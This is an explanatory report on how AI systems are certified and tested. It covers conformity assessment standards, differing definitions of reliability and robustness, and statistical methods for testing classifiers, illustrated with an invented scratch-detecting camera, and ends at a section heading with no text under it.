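# Certification and reliability standards for AI systems in industry

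## Standards, testing, certification and accreditation

In AI certification, an independent body examines an AI product, or the company behind it, and states in writing that it meets a set of requirements. Buyers can seldom inspect a trained model themselves, and governments want some assurance before a system that could injure people goes on sale. Industry and regulators first developed certification methods for goods such as electrical appliances, food and radio equipment, and later extended them to software and to the way companies manage their work. These methods are called conformity assessment, a term that covers any procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements.

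The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the rules for the assessors. Most of these rules are in the ISO/IEC 17000 series, which has separate standards for laboratories, inspectors, certifiers and the organisations that supervise them.

An invented example helps show how standards, testing, certification and accreditation fit together. A company sells factories a camera system that photographs metal door handles on a conveyor belt and flags any with a scratch or dent. A neural network trained on photographs of good and bad handles decides which ones to flag. The company wants to convince factories that the system works.

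### The basic terms

A standard is an agreed document that sets requirements, definitions or test methods. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC’s of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguish performance standards from design standards. A performance standard for a water pipe gives the pressure the pipe must withstand and a way to test a sample. A design standard might require copper of a certain gauge and diameter, which rules out steel however strong it is. They prefer performance standards where possible, because these leave manufacturers free to improve the design. For the camera, a performance standard could cap the share of scratched handles the system misses. A design standard could prescribe the type of neural network, but it would probably become outdated quickly.

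A test report records what a laboratory measured on particular items. A certificate is an independent body's written statement that requirements are met. Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or certification body is competent to do its work. The owner of a certification scheme writes the rules on which products the scheme covers, which requirements apply and how assessors must check them. The scheme owner and the body that issues the certificates may be different organisations.

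### Checks by the maker, the buyer and an independent body

The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO/IEC, 2020) classifies checks by the checker's interest in the product. A first-party check comes from the organisation that provides the product. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in it, such as a purchaser or a consumer group. The standard also classes checks by regulators that enforce consumer protection law as second-party. A third-party check comes from an organisation that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

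Whether a check is first-party depends more on who controls the work than on whose name is on the report. If the camera company hires an outside consultant but directs the tests itself, the check is still first-party.

A statement that a product meets the requirements is called a declaration when the maker issues it and a certification when a third party does. The vocabulary has no special word for a buyer's attestation. Carnahan and Phelps write that regulators and industries generally use declarations where a faulty product would do little harm, where penalties deter false claims, or where someone can remove bad products from the market. Certification can give more confidence because the certifier has to decide free of commercial and financial pressure.

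All three kinds of check could apply to the camera. The maker tests it on stored photographs, a factory tries it on its own line for two weeks, and an independent laboratory tests it for a certification body. The trial may well be the best evidence for that factory because it uses the factory's own handles and lighting, but it is much less useful to another buyer that makes hinges.

### The chain from committee to buyer

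**The standards committee** sets the requirements. For AI, a joint ISO and IEC subcommittee called SC 42, which first met in Beijing in April 2018, does much of this work. An international standard needs the approval of at least 75% of the member bodies that vote. Any gap in a standard also limits the testing, certification and accreditation that rely on it. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a standard for coffee pots that covers the safety of the cord but ignores the heating element. Meeting it would not establish that a pot is electrically safe. A camera standard that counted missed scratches but ignored dents would have the same defect, however well the later steps were carried out.

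**The scheme owner** turns the standard into a working procedure. A draft revision of ISO/IEC 17067, the guide to schemes, describes this role (ISO/IEC, 2025); the draft has since moved to the approval stage. The owner can be any of several kinds of organisation, such as a government, a trade association or a certification body. It decides how assessors take samples, how long a certificate lasts, and how much the maker can change the product before it must be reassessed. Detailed rules give consistent results but can hold back improvement. Looser rules fit many products, though two certifiers can do quite different amounts of work under the same scheme. The scheme owner gives the rules to the laboratories and certification bodies.

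Under our imaginary scheme, the camera company would apply by submitting a complete unit running software version 3.2, an installation manual that specifies the lighting and conveyor speed, and a statement of which handles the system is meant to inspect and for which defects. It would also submit records of the training photographs, its own test results and its procedure for releasing updates.

**The laboratory** tests what it receives, and ISO/IEC 17025 sets out what it needs to produce valid results. In our example, the laboratory might run 5,000 handles past the camera after human inspectors have marked every defect, then count the misses and false alarms. If the customer wants a "pass" or "fail", the laboratory needs a decision rule that takes measurement uncertainty into account (*Conformity Assessment Schemes*, 2026, slides from the accreditation body PJLA).

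The test report that goes to the certification body covers only the items tested. European Accreditation's *42.1 Question on Reporting* rejects a laboratory's argument that it could leave out the usual statement to this effect because the report already gave the product's serial number. Every report needs the statement so that nobody mistakes a test report for a product certificate. A2LA, an American accreditation body, wrote in April 2026 that customers increasingly ask laboratories to apply old results to new model numbers, sometimes years after the test, often saying that the hardware is identical and only the label or firmware differs. A laboratory may list such models in an annex as information from the customer, but ISO/IEC 17025 gives it no authority to declare them equivalent. That judgement belongs to the manufacturer or to a certifier working under a suitable scheme.

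**The certification body** makes the judgement that the laboratory may not. For products it works under ISO/IEC 17065. Its staff review whether the evidence is suitable and sufficient, decide, and issue the certificate, which can cover more than the samples on the test bench. How much more depends on the scheme. ISO/IEC list several common types:

- In type 1a, the certifier examines samples and certifies the product type. Its statement does not extend to units made later. The manufacturer declares on its own account that those match.
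- In type 1b, the certificate covers one whole batch.
- In types 2 to 5, the certifier comes back. It takes fresh samples from the market, the factory or both, and in most of these types it also examines the production process. Type 5 allows an audit of the maker's management system as well.
- Type 6 is for services and processes.

The repeat checks, called surveillance, can use samples from shops, which can reveal damage done in distribution, but by then customers already own faulty goods. Testing samples from the factory catches problems earlier but misses anything that happens on the way to the customer.

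An accreditation body assesses laboratories and certifiers, not the products they test or certify. It works under ISO/IEC 17011 and attests that these organisations are competent, impartial and consistent at specific tasks. Accreditation for electrical safety tests therefore does not show that a laboratory can evaluate a neural network. ISO notes that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it may still be reputable.

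No higher body accredits the accreditors. Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditation bodies attest to their own compliance with ISO/IEC 17011. As a safeguard, accreditors evaluate one another. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), which replaced two older international associations on 1 January 2026, runs this arrangement worldwide, which also helps certificates gain acceptance abroad.

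The regulator, where there is one, decides which assessors to accept and can add its own requirements. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognises private laboratories that test workplace products. It requires them to meet ISO/IEC 17025, ISO/IEC 17065 and its own policies, and it audits them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires the private bodies that certify radio transmitters to re-test samples and report the results to it every year.

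Buyers need to know which version of the system and which use a certificate covers, which scheme it was issued under and when it expires. They can look up accredited certificates in IAF CertSearch, an online database, or ask the certifier. A seller's claim to be "certified by ISO" is wrong, because ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone.

### What the camera's certificate would cover

If the system passes, the certification body would issue a certificate listing the maker, the camera model, software version 3.2, the standard and its edition, and the name of the scheme. It would also state the certified use, which is finding scratches and dents above a stated size on polished metal handles under the lighting described in the manual, and give an expiry date or the conditions for keeping the certificate.

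A factory could not infer from this that the camera works on brushed steel, under a skylight, or after the update to version 3.3. It also could not infer that the camera is better than a competitor's, unless the standard ranked products. It could not be sure that the camera will catch every scratch, because a standard that allows a small share of misses allows them in certified products too. ISO/IEC add that a statement of conformity does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee.

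### Products, organisations and people

The certificate above covers a product, but the camera company could also seek one for its management system, meaning the way it organises its work to reach its objectives. Certifiers of management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. They review the company's documented policies and procedures, audit whether it applies them, and keep auditing after certification. The best-known management system standard is ISO 9001, for quality management; ISO/IEC 42001 is the counterpart for AI.

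Sellers have an obvious reason to blur the difference between these two certificates, and standards bodies have warned against it for years. According to IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a 2009 statement since replaced by a later document, ISO 9001 sets requirements for a company's quality management system, "not for its products". Certification should give confidence that the company can consistently deliver what customers and the law require. It does not mean that every item will conform or that the product is better than others. IAF and ISO's *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000*, on food safety, makes the same distinction and warns that certified companies may still have to recall food. Similarly, a camera maker with a management certificate may have careful procedures for testing and complaints but still sell a camera that misses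 one scratch in five.

A certificate can also cover a person's competence at a defined task, in which case the certifier follows ISO/IEC 17024. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026) announced the first revision of that standard since 2012. A scheme can combine different objects of certification. ISO/IEC describe one in which a maintenance process meets the requirements only if a certified person carries out the work. A scheme for the camera could likewise require certified installers, since even the best model would perform badly in poor lighting.

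### Voluntary and compulsory certification

The same laboratory and certifier may work under both voluntary and compulsory schemes. ENERGY STAR, the US label for efficient appliances, is voluntary, but manufacturers that want the label must have their products independently certified. US law requires independent testing of children's products and enforces this through penalties, import checks and recalls. Compulsory rules do not always involve a third party. Under the European Union's CE marking, many manufacturers assess their own products.

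Contracts can also make a voluntary certificate compulsory in practice. No law may require a certificate for a camera that finds scratches, but if the largest carmakers refuse to buy without one, the manufacturer has little choice but to get it. Part of the same product may also fall under a compulsory rule. If the camera contains a radio transmitter, the FCC requires the transmitter to be certified before sale in the United States. That certificate is valid but doesn't cover how well the camera finds scratches, which a buyer who sees only that the camera is "certified" may not realize.

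World Trade Organization rules forbid governments to apply conformity assessment to imports more strictly than is needed for adequate confidence that the products conform, given the risks if they do not.

### Why AI strains the system

ISO/IEC trace the vocabulary of conformity assessment to certification of "traditional manufactured goods", and the scheme types still reflect that origin. A kettle's designers know why it switches off when the water boils, but certifiers still need to check that later kettles match the one that passed, so they return to the factory for more samples. Copies of software are identical, so sampling more of them reveals almost nothing.

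The camera's engineers never wrote down what a scratch looks like; the network learned its criteria from the training photographs. An assessor will not find the rule in the design documents, and so has to rely much more on the data and on tests. Those tests cover 5,000 handles, but finishes, smudges and shadows can vary endlessly. If the factory switches to a new polish, the system may start to fail even though nobody has changed it, and a certifier who visits only the maker's premises will not see the problem. A chatbot has a far wider range of inputs, because users can type any sentence.

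Updates are a problem even for ordinary electronics, as the A2LA warning about firmware shows. Retraining a network is a harder problem, because new training data can change its answers on handles that the old version judged correctly. Requiring a full reassessment after every retraining may make the scheme too expensive for the maker, but if the scheme owner allows unlimited changes, certificates will soon cover software that nobody runs any more. The draft ISO/IEC guide tells scheme owners to state how much change they allow, but leaves the amount to them.

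A company that makes inspection cameras may buy a pre-trained vision model from one firm and labelled photographs from another. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the work of an international group of experts, found no well-developed framework for dividing responsibility among such suppliers or for deciding whom a certifier should ask to verify a claim. It also found that early AI management standards often left open what "responsible" AI was supposed to achieve, which the group wanted governments to settle. Checking handles for scratches raises few questions of this kind, but ranking job applicants raises many, because a laboratory cannot measure fairness until someone has decided what counts as fair.

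The same group nevertheless argued that the fundamentals of certification still work for generative AI if they are applied rigorously and with a strong focus on risk. It pointed to the long record of IEC 61508, a safety standard that covers critical software. Its evidence came from interviews and discussion, and some contributors worked for firms that sell audits and related services. The argument is fairly persuasive for the camera, where the task is narrow and the maker can fix the lighting and the type of handle. It is less persuasive for products whose makers cannot list the uses in advance.

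## How standards define reliability for AI

In the engineering definition, which predates AI standards, a reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. AI standards use the same term, but they differ on whether time matters and on whether a wrong answer counts as a failure.

### Failures per hour

The simplest formula for reliability is

R(t) = exp(−λt)

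where R(t) is the probability that an item runs for a time t without failing, and λ is its failure rate. A pump with a failure rate of 0.001 per hour fails once in 1,000 hours on average. Its chance of running for 100 hours without failure is exp(−0.1), or about 0.90. Its chance of reaching 1,000 hours is only about 0.37.

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, meaning that an old pump is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Bearings and seals wear out, so engineers often use the Weibull model for them, which has an extra parameter that lets the rate rise with age. Hours of use are a sensible measure in both models, because heat, friction and load act on a part whenever it runs.

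A trained network does not wear out. Version 3.2 of the door-handle camera will classify the same photograph the same way in ten years. Whether it fails depends on the images it receives. Suppose it inspects 500 handles an hour and gets one in 500,000 wrong. That is 0.001 failures per hour, and the formula again gives a probability of about 0.90 for 100 hours without a failure. If the factory then changes its polish and the camera gets one handle in 5,000 wrong, the rate rises to 0.1 failures per hour, and the probability falls to about 1 in 22,000. The software has not changed, so λ depends on the handles as well as the camera.

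Backup units help less with AI systems than with mechanical equipment. If each pump has a 10% chance of failing during a job, two independent pumps will both fail about 1% of the time. But a second camera running the same neural network will probably miss a scratch that the first one missed.

SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, has proposed a technical specification, *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), that would apply failure statistics to AI. ISO/IEC still list it as a working draft. The method is to collect a system's failure logs, fit a statistical model to them and predict future failures. ISO/IEC's *Outline for Form 4*, which accompanies the proposal, cites an analysis of driverless cars that counted a failure whenever the car gave a warning or the test driver had to take over. One type of curve fitted the records of Waymo and Cruise, a second fitted those of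 Pony AI and a third fitted those of Zoox. ISO/IEC suggest that sample size, speed and type of road may explain the differences. If so, a curve fitted to logs from quiet suburbs is of little use for predicting failures in a city centre, and the method works only where future inputs resemble those in the logs.

### Three documents compared

Buyers and certifiers are likely to meet three sets of definitions. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) supplies the vocabulary for other AI standards. *Quality model for AI systems* (ISO/IEC 25059, 2023) divides quality into characteristics and sub-characteristics that an evaluator can consider one at a time. The third set is in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as a voluntary guide for organisations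 in any sector.

| Document | Reliability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989:2022 | "property of consistent intended behaviour and results" | A separate property, listed beside reliability under trustworthiness |
| ISO/IEC 25059:2023 | A characteristic with five parts: maturity, availability, fault tolerance, recoverability and robustness | A part of reliability: how far a system can "maintain its level of functional correctness under any circumstances" |
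| NIST framework 1.0 (2023) | The engineering definition, with a time interval and stated conditions | Ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances" |

NIST and ISO/IEC 25059 both define reliability over a period of time, but ISO/IEC 22989 does not. ISO/IEC 25059 keeps its definition from ISO/IEC 25010, an older quality model for ordinary software. The definitions of robustness also differ. NIST's refers to "a variety of circumstances", which a laboratory can test once someone has listed them. The one in ISO/IEC 25059 refers to "any circumstances", and because no laboratory can test them all, a report under that standard can only give results for the circumstances that the laboratory tried.

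The documents are least consistent about correctness. According to the 2024 proposal, ISO/IEC 22989 elsewhere describes a reliable system as one that gives the required predictions and decisions "consistently correctly", but the proposal also says that reliability assessment "does not determine whether an AI output is factually correct". Yet in the outline, ISO/IEC class it as a reliability failure when an AI agent receives an unexpected combination of inputs and proposes overlapping meetings. ISO/IEC 25059 puts correctness under a separate characteristic, functional suitability. A camera that consistently misses one scratch in five, in any light, would therefore do badly on correctness and quite well on robustness. A buyer who reads that a system is "99.9% reliable" needs to ask what the tester counted as a failure.

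Robustness is one of the sub-characteristics that ISO/IEC 25059 adds for AI to the older software quality model. Others are functional adaptability (how well the system learns from data and past actions), transparency, and two that concern a person's ability to intervene. The standard also adds a note to the definition of functional correctness, because some errors are normal in machine-learning systems.

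NIST pairs reliability with validity. A system is valid if there is objective evidence that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. The door-handle camera might run for months without a fault on a hinge production line and still not be valid for that use. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, which include safety, security, transparency, explainability, privacy and fairness. These characteristics can conflict. For example, protecting privacy can reduce accuracy when data are scarce.

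All three documents are under revision. The ballot on a second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 closed on 12 March 2026, and the European committee lists July 2027 as the publication date for CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025). The draft keeps robustness under reliability, renames maturity "faultlessness", and adds environmental sustainability and a model for AI services. ISO/IEC 22989 is still in its first edition, though a draft amendment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), would add generative AI. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 of its framework for comment. The draft's title replaces "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's new term for AI. According to a note since added to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told NIST in a July 2025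 plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Removing them would not affect the definition of reliability.

### One Korean word for two ideas

Korean schemes use the word 신뢰성 (silloeseong), which English sources translate as either "reliability" or "trustworthiness". Both translations can be right. A 신뢰성 test on a hard disk measures reliability, but the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a South Korean standards and testing body, uses the same word for its AI certificate, whose English name is "Certification of AI Trustworthiness".

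The wider meaning fits the AI scheme better. TTA's guidebook for developers of trustworthy AI contains 67 verification items. Fourteen come under requirements to remove bias, and another eleven deal with explaining the system and its results. None covers how often the system fails in a given time. An English article that calls the certificate a "reliability certificate" will lead readers to expect a failure rate.

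The ambiguity can also affect the case for new standards. ISO/IEC's 2024 proposal lists national policies that call for reliable AI, including South Korea's 2019 AI strategy. In the proposal's English, the strategy calls for a quality management system that verifies "reliability". If the Korean original uses 신뢰성, which can mean trustworthiness as well as reliability, the government may also have wanted checks on fairness and transparency. The strategy would then be weaker support for a standard on failure statistics.

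### Turning a property into a checkable requirement

An assessor can check "robustness" only after someone has turned it into an answerable question. OECD's *Guidelines for Development of Trustworthy AI*, a catalogue entry on the Korean guidebook, describes how TTA and the science ministry did this. They collected technical requirements from international policies and standards, removed duplicates, and reviewed the rest with planners, project leaders, professors and policymakers. They ended up with 15 requirements, which they split into the 67 items.

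One requirement, for example, covers abnormal data and the robustness of the data set. One item under it is whether the developer has implemented techniques to detect outliers in the training data. The camera company could respond by showing a program that flags oddly bright photographs and a record of what staff did about them. An assessor can check this evidence fairly easily, but it does not show whether the camera now misses fewer scratches.

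TTA staff, in consultation with NIST, also mapped the guidebook to NIST's framework (NIST, 2024). Only 4 of the guidebook's 67 items have no counterpart in the framework, but 19 of the framework's 72 subcategories have none in the guidebook. If a Korean company checked its system against the guidebook alone, an American customer would therefore find about a quarter of NIST's framework missing, even though 94% of the guidebook's items correspond to something in that framework.

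Three of the four unmatched Korean items are practical instructions about data, such as plotting the distribution of the training data or collecting it with different kinds of device. Several of the unmatched American subcategories concern decisions and evidence, including setting the organisation's risk tolerance, documenting test sets and metrics, and deciding whether the system achieves its purpose and should go ahead.

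Items matched in the mapping can still have different requirements. Under NIST's subcategory on reliability, the developer should demonstrate that the system is "valid and reliable" and document the limits of that finding. The mapping links this subcategory to two Korean items. One covers whether the developer has obtained a simulator, if the system needs a virtual test environment, and the other covers whether the developer explains the scope and limitations of the service. A company could answer yes to both without having shown that its product works. The mapping helps readers find related items in the two documents, but it is not evidence that passing one means passing the other.

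Under the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), developers first decide what level of quality the use demands. For safety, the level depends on how serious the harm could be and whether a person could avert it. Performance has three levels: level 2 if the system must reach a stated target, level 1 if the target is a best effort, and level 0 if nobody has set a target yet. The level determines how thorough the work on data coverage, model correctness and stability has to be, but the developer and customer still have to agree on the accuracy figure. The door-handle camera would need less evidence than a camera that stops a press when it sees a hand.

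A requirement can also be numerical. The table of contents of ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft standard on measuring robustness, lists a method based on how far performance drops. For our camera, such a requirement might allow the share of missed scratches to rise by no more than one percentage point when the lamps are 20% dimmer. A general standard can specify the measure, and perhaps the change in lighting to test, but the limit of one percentage point is much harder to standardise.

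### Who sets the passing score?

Most general AI standards specify what to measure but not what score is needed to pass. ISO/IEC 25059 defines correctness by "the needed degree of precision" but does not specify that degree. NIST leaves "precise threshold values" to human judgement. ISO/IEC is developing a fuller set of measures in *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems*, but measures do not set a passing score by themselves.

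Critics call such standards empty because a company can measure everything on the list, get poor results and still conform. TTA and the Korean ministry had a similar complaint about international recommendations and regulations, which they found too abstract to give clear criteria for evaluating AI. Their own guidebook only partly solves the problem, since its items are concrete but do not set scores.

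The committees reply that an acceptable error rate depends on the use. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) make this case in detail in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. Bisconti and Galisai want general standards to define the tests and the form of the evidence, and sector-specific documents called profiles to set the thresholds. A profile for hospital triage could set the minimum shares of sick patients the system must catch and of healthy patients it must clear. A rail profile could use the same families of tests with quite different limits.

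This answers the demand for one universal number, but it does not help a certifier whose sector has no profile, because someone still has to choose the threshold. If the manufacturer chooses it, the certificate may show only that the product met a target the manufacturer expected it to meet. A scheme owner can reduce this problem by requiring the certificate to state the threshold, who set it and why. The factory could then see that the camera passed with a miss rate of one in five and choose a different camera.

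Thresholds also require repeatable measurements. Bisconti and Galisai concede that evaluation methods for AI are immature, that the same model can give different outputs on the same input, and that small changes in a data set can cause large drops in performance. If one laboratory measures 96% and another 93% on the same system, whether it meets a 95% threshold depends on which laboratory tests it. Bisconti and Galisai propose that laboratories report confidence intervals and the variation between runs, and that standards define how much variation is acceptable.

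Where nobody yet knows the right threshold, they suggest releasing the system in stages, with safeguards and monitoring for early signs of trouble. This is sensible for a product its maker can withdraw quickly, but it is harder to fit into a scheme that requires a pass-or-fail decision before the first sale.

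## Testing systems that classify and predict

A laboratory can test a classifier by comparing each of its answers with the known correct answer. For the door-handle camera, the correct answer is the human inspectors' verdict on each handle. Other systems predict a number, such as the days left before a bearing fails, and the laboratory checks how far off the predictions were. Chatbots write free text, which can seldom be checked against a single correct answer, so testing them requires other methods.

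The main document for testing classifiers is ISO/IEC TS 4213, *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), a technical specification. It describes five steps: decide the task, choose the metrics, run the evaluation, collect the outputs and compute the results. A full standard, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, will replace it and also cover systems that predict numbers, form groups or make recommendations. ISO/IEC registered the draft on 29 May 2026.

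### Deciding what to test

ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI — Part 2* (TS 42119-2), a technical specification published in November 2025, applies an older family of software-testing standards to AI. Testers first list the risks, rate each by likelihood and severity, and choose tests for the largest ones. If a missed dent would lose the factory a customer and a false alarm would waste one good handle, the laboratory should spend most of its effort on misses. TS 42119-2 also adds two stages to the usual software tests, one to check the data behind the model and one to check the model by itself. Testers then check the complete product, because a good model can still be installed in a faulty camera, such as one with a flickering lamp.

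The laboratory then writes down the conditions of use, such as the lighting and conveyor speed given in the camera's manual. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025), the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 on statistical tests, requires this description. It also requires the pass mark to be set before the test, because a tester who sets it afterwards can nearly always find one that the product meets. Voting by ISO/IEC members on the draft closed on 28 April 2026.

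The next step is to choose metrics. Suppose 2,000 of the laboratory's 5,000 handles are defective, and the camera misses 12 of them and wrongly flags 30 of the 3,000 good ones.

| Metric | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of defective handles that the camera flags | 1,988 / 2,000 = 99.4% |
| Specificity | Share of good handles that it passes | 2,970 / 3,000 = 99.0% |
| Precision | Share of flagged handles that are defective | 1,988 / 2,018 = 98.5% |
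| Accuracy | Share of all handles that it judges correctly | 4,958 / 5,000 = 99.2% |

Some of these figures will be quite different in a factory. Defective handles make up 40% of the test set, because a laboratory that tested an ordinary day's output would find hardly any defects. On a line where one handle in 1,000 is defective, 100,000 handles include 100 defective ones. If recall and specificity stay the same, the camera flags about 99 of them and about 1,000 good ones, so precision falls to about 9%. Accuracy is of little use on such a line, since a camera that passed every handle would be 99.9% accurate.

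### A test set the maker has not seen

Under TS 4213, developers may not use test samples to train or tune the model. They also need to separate related samples, not just identical ones. ISO/IEC give the example of a system that tells native from non-native Spanish speakers. If the same woman's recordings are in both the training and test sets, the system can recognise her voice and get the answer right without learning anything about accents. Keeping each speaker in only one set prevents this. For the camera, each production batch should be kept in one set, since two handles from the same batch may carry marks from the same worn tool.

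Differences in how the data were collected can also reveal the correct label, which ISO/IEC call a channel effect. If all the cat pictures in a data set are high-resolution and all the dog pictures are low-resolution, a classifier can learn to sort by resolution. A laboratory would create the same problem if it photographed its defective handles on Monday and the good ones on Tuesday under a new lamp.

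It is safest for the laboratory to get handles from several factories itself and keep the photographs secret. Even a secret test set becomes less useful if the maker fails, retrains the network and tries again, because the maker learns a little more about what the set contains from each result.

Human inspectors supply the right answers, and they make mistakes too. TS 4213 mentions Cohen's kappa as a measure of how well they agree:

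κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of handles on which two inspectors agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each inspector calls 40% of the handles defective, they would agree on 52% by chance. If they actually agree on 95%, κ is about 0.90. That is high, but it leaves 250 handles in dispute, and the camera missed only 12. The laboratory has to settle the disputes, perhaps with a third inspector or a measuring instrument, before it can put much trust in the miss rate.

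### How far off the miss rate could be

A system that misses 12 of 2,000 defective handles has a measured miss rate of 0.6%, but another 2,000 from the same source might have produced 8 misses, or 17. The standard error is √(0.006 × 0.994 / 2,000), or about 0.17 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a rough 95% interval, but this is unreliable with so few misses. Wilson's method works better for small counts and gives an interval of about 0.3% to 1.0%. If the laboratory repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true miss rate.

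This calculation assumes that each handle is independent of the others. Handles from one batch share a polish and a set of tools, so if the camera misses one, it is more likely to miss the next. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of handles per batch and ρ is the correlation between results within a batch. If the 2,000 handles came in 100 batches of 20 and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The sample is then worth only 2,000 / 2.9, or about 690 independent handles, and the interval widens to about 0.2% to 1.5%. Under a scheme that allows at most 1% misses, a laboratory that ignored the batches might pass a camera that a more careful one would not. Taking two handles from each of 1,000 batches would have been better: the design effect would be 1.1, and the same number of handles would be worth about 1,820.

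A new version can make fewer errors than the old one by chance. Suppose version 3.3 misses 7 of the same 2,000 handles, and version 3.2 misses 12. The McNemar test, one of several in TS 4213, uses only the handles on which the two versions disagree. If both miss the same 4, version 3.2 alone misses 8 and version 3.3 alone misses 3. Tossing a coin for each of those 11 handles would give a split at least this uneven about 23% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the update helped.

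### Tests with no failures

A scheme could instead require a run of tests without a single failure. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs a run so long that a system with failure rate p would get through it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

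For a bound of 1%, the formula gives 298.1, so the tester needs 299 tests without a failure. A bound of 0.1% requires 2,995. When the bound p is small, the required number of tests n is close to 3/p, which makes the method impractical for very rare failures.

The formula assumes that every test has the same chance of failure, that the results are independent, that the inputs are a random sample of those the system will receive in use, and that the tester notices every failure. Results from handles in the same batch are not independent. With a design effect of 2.9, the tester would need roughly 870 handles instead of 299.

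The tester must also fix the sample size n in advance and count every attempt. A camera with a true miss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If its maker can try ten times with fresh handles and report only the best run, the chance rises to about 40%.

Good products also often fail this test. A camera that misses 0.6% of defects, below the 1% limit, would miss at least one of 299 defective handles about 83% of the time. A test that allows one miss in 473 defective handles supports the same claim, but this camera would fail it about 78% of the time. A product will pass reliably only if its miss rate is far below the limit, or if the test is much longer and allows more misses.

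### Noise, lighting and deliberate attacks

ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 1* (2021), a technical report, gives an overview of robustness tests. Under the Part 3 draft, the tester lists the disturbances the system is likely to meet, applies them separately and then in meaningful combinations, and compares the resulting drop in performance with the limit. For the camera, these disturbances could include a dimmer lamp, electronic noise from the sensor and blur from a faster conveyor.

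The laboratory can dim the real lamp or darken stored photographs. Darkening photographs is cheaper, and the tester can compare the same handle with and without the disturbance. But the simulation may omit some effects of real dim light. For example, darkening every pixel by 20% does not add the extra grain that a sensor produces in dim light.

Random noise rarely produces the most damaging change to an image, so adversarial tests search for that change. The fast gradient sign method calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would push the network towards a wrong answer, then shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in that direction. Projected gradient descent repeats this in smaller steps and caps the total change. The laboratory then reports the share of altered photographs that the network misclassifies, a figure that means little without the size of the cap and the name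 of the attack. These tests matter most where somebody gains from an error. A supplier paid for each accepted handle might gain from one, but would have to alter the metal instead of the pixels.

### Formal bounds

A tester can try many noise patterns and still miss one that changes the system's answer. Formal methods can prove that no small change to a given input will do so. For example, a toy classifier might look at two pixels, x and y, and call a handle defective if 3x − 2y is greater than 1. In one photograph, x is 0.8 and y is 0.3, so the score is 1.8. If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score is 3 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.3. This is still above 1, so one calculation proves that no change within that limit can alter the answer. If each pixel can change by up to 0.2, the lowest score is 0.8, so the answer can change.

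One common way to check a neural network is to calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each neuron could take. The calculated ranges tend to be wider than the true ones, so the program may be unable to prove something that is true. Under ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the second part of the series, a check can therefore end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

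Such a proof typically covers one photograph and a stated amount of change. It does not show that the original answer was right, and a limit on pixel changes poorly describes the effect of a new polish. In the Part 3 draft, ISO/IEC treat statistical tests as a complement to such proofs because the tests span a much wider range of conditions, though they cannot guarantee that no failure exists.

### When the factory differs from the test set

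The interval of 0.3% to 1.0% accounts for chance in the laboratory's selection of handles, but not for differences between those handles and a factory's. Suppose that, of the 2,000 defective handles, 1,800 had scratches and 200 had dents, and the camera missed 4 of the scratched handles and 8 of the dented ones. In a factory where half the defects are dents, the expected miss rate is 0.5 × 0.22% + 0.5 × 4%, or about 2.1%, which is more than three times the laboratory's rate.

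A buyer who knows the factory's mix can do this calculation if the report gives scratches and dents separately. The calculation will not help with a finish that the test set left out. The Part 3 draft gives the example of a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany. Testing it on Austrian German tells users what to expect in Austria, without making Austria part of its intended use. The laboratory could likewise test a few hundred brushed-steel handles and report the result separately. The draft also requires organisations to collect data regularly from the system in use and check them against the original limits.

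A useful test report would therefore give the software version, the conditions, the source of the handles and the number of batches. It would also give the counts behind each percentage, the interval and how it was calculated, the strength of each disturbance, and the results for each type of defect. TS 42119-2 requires documentation that follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3, an existing software standard. TS 4213 recommends reporting any known channel effects in the training data.

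### A facial emotion recogniser

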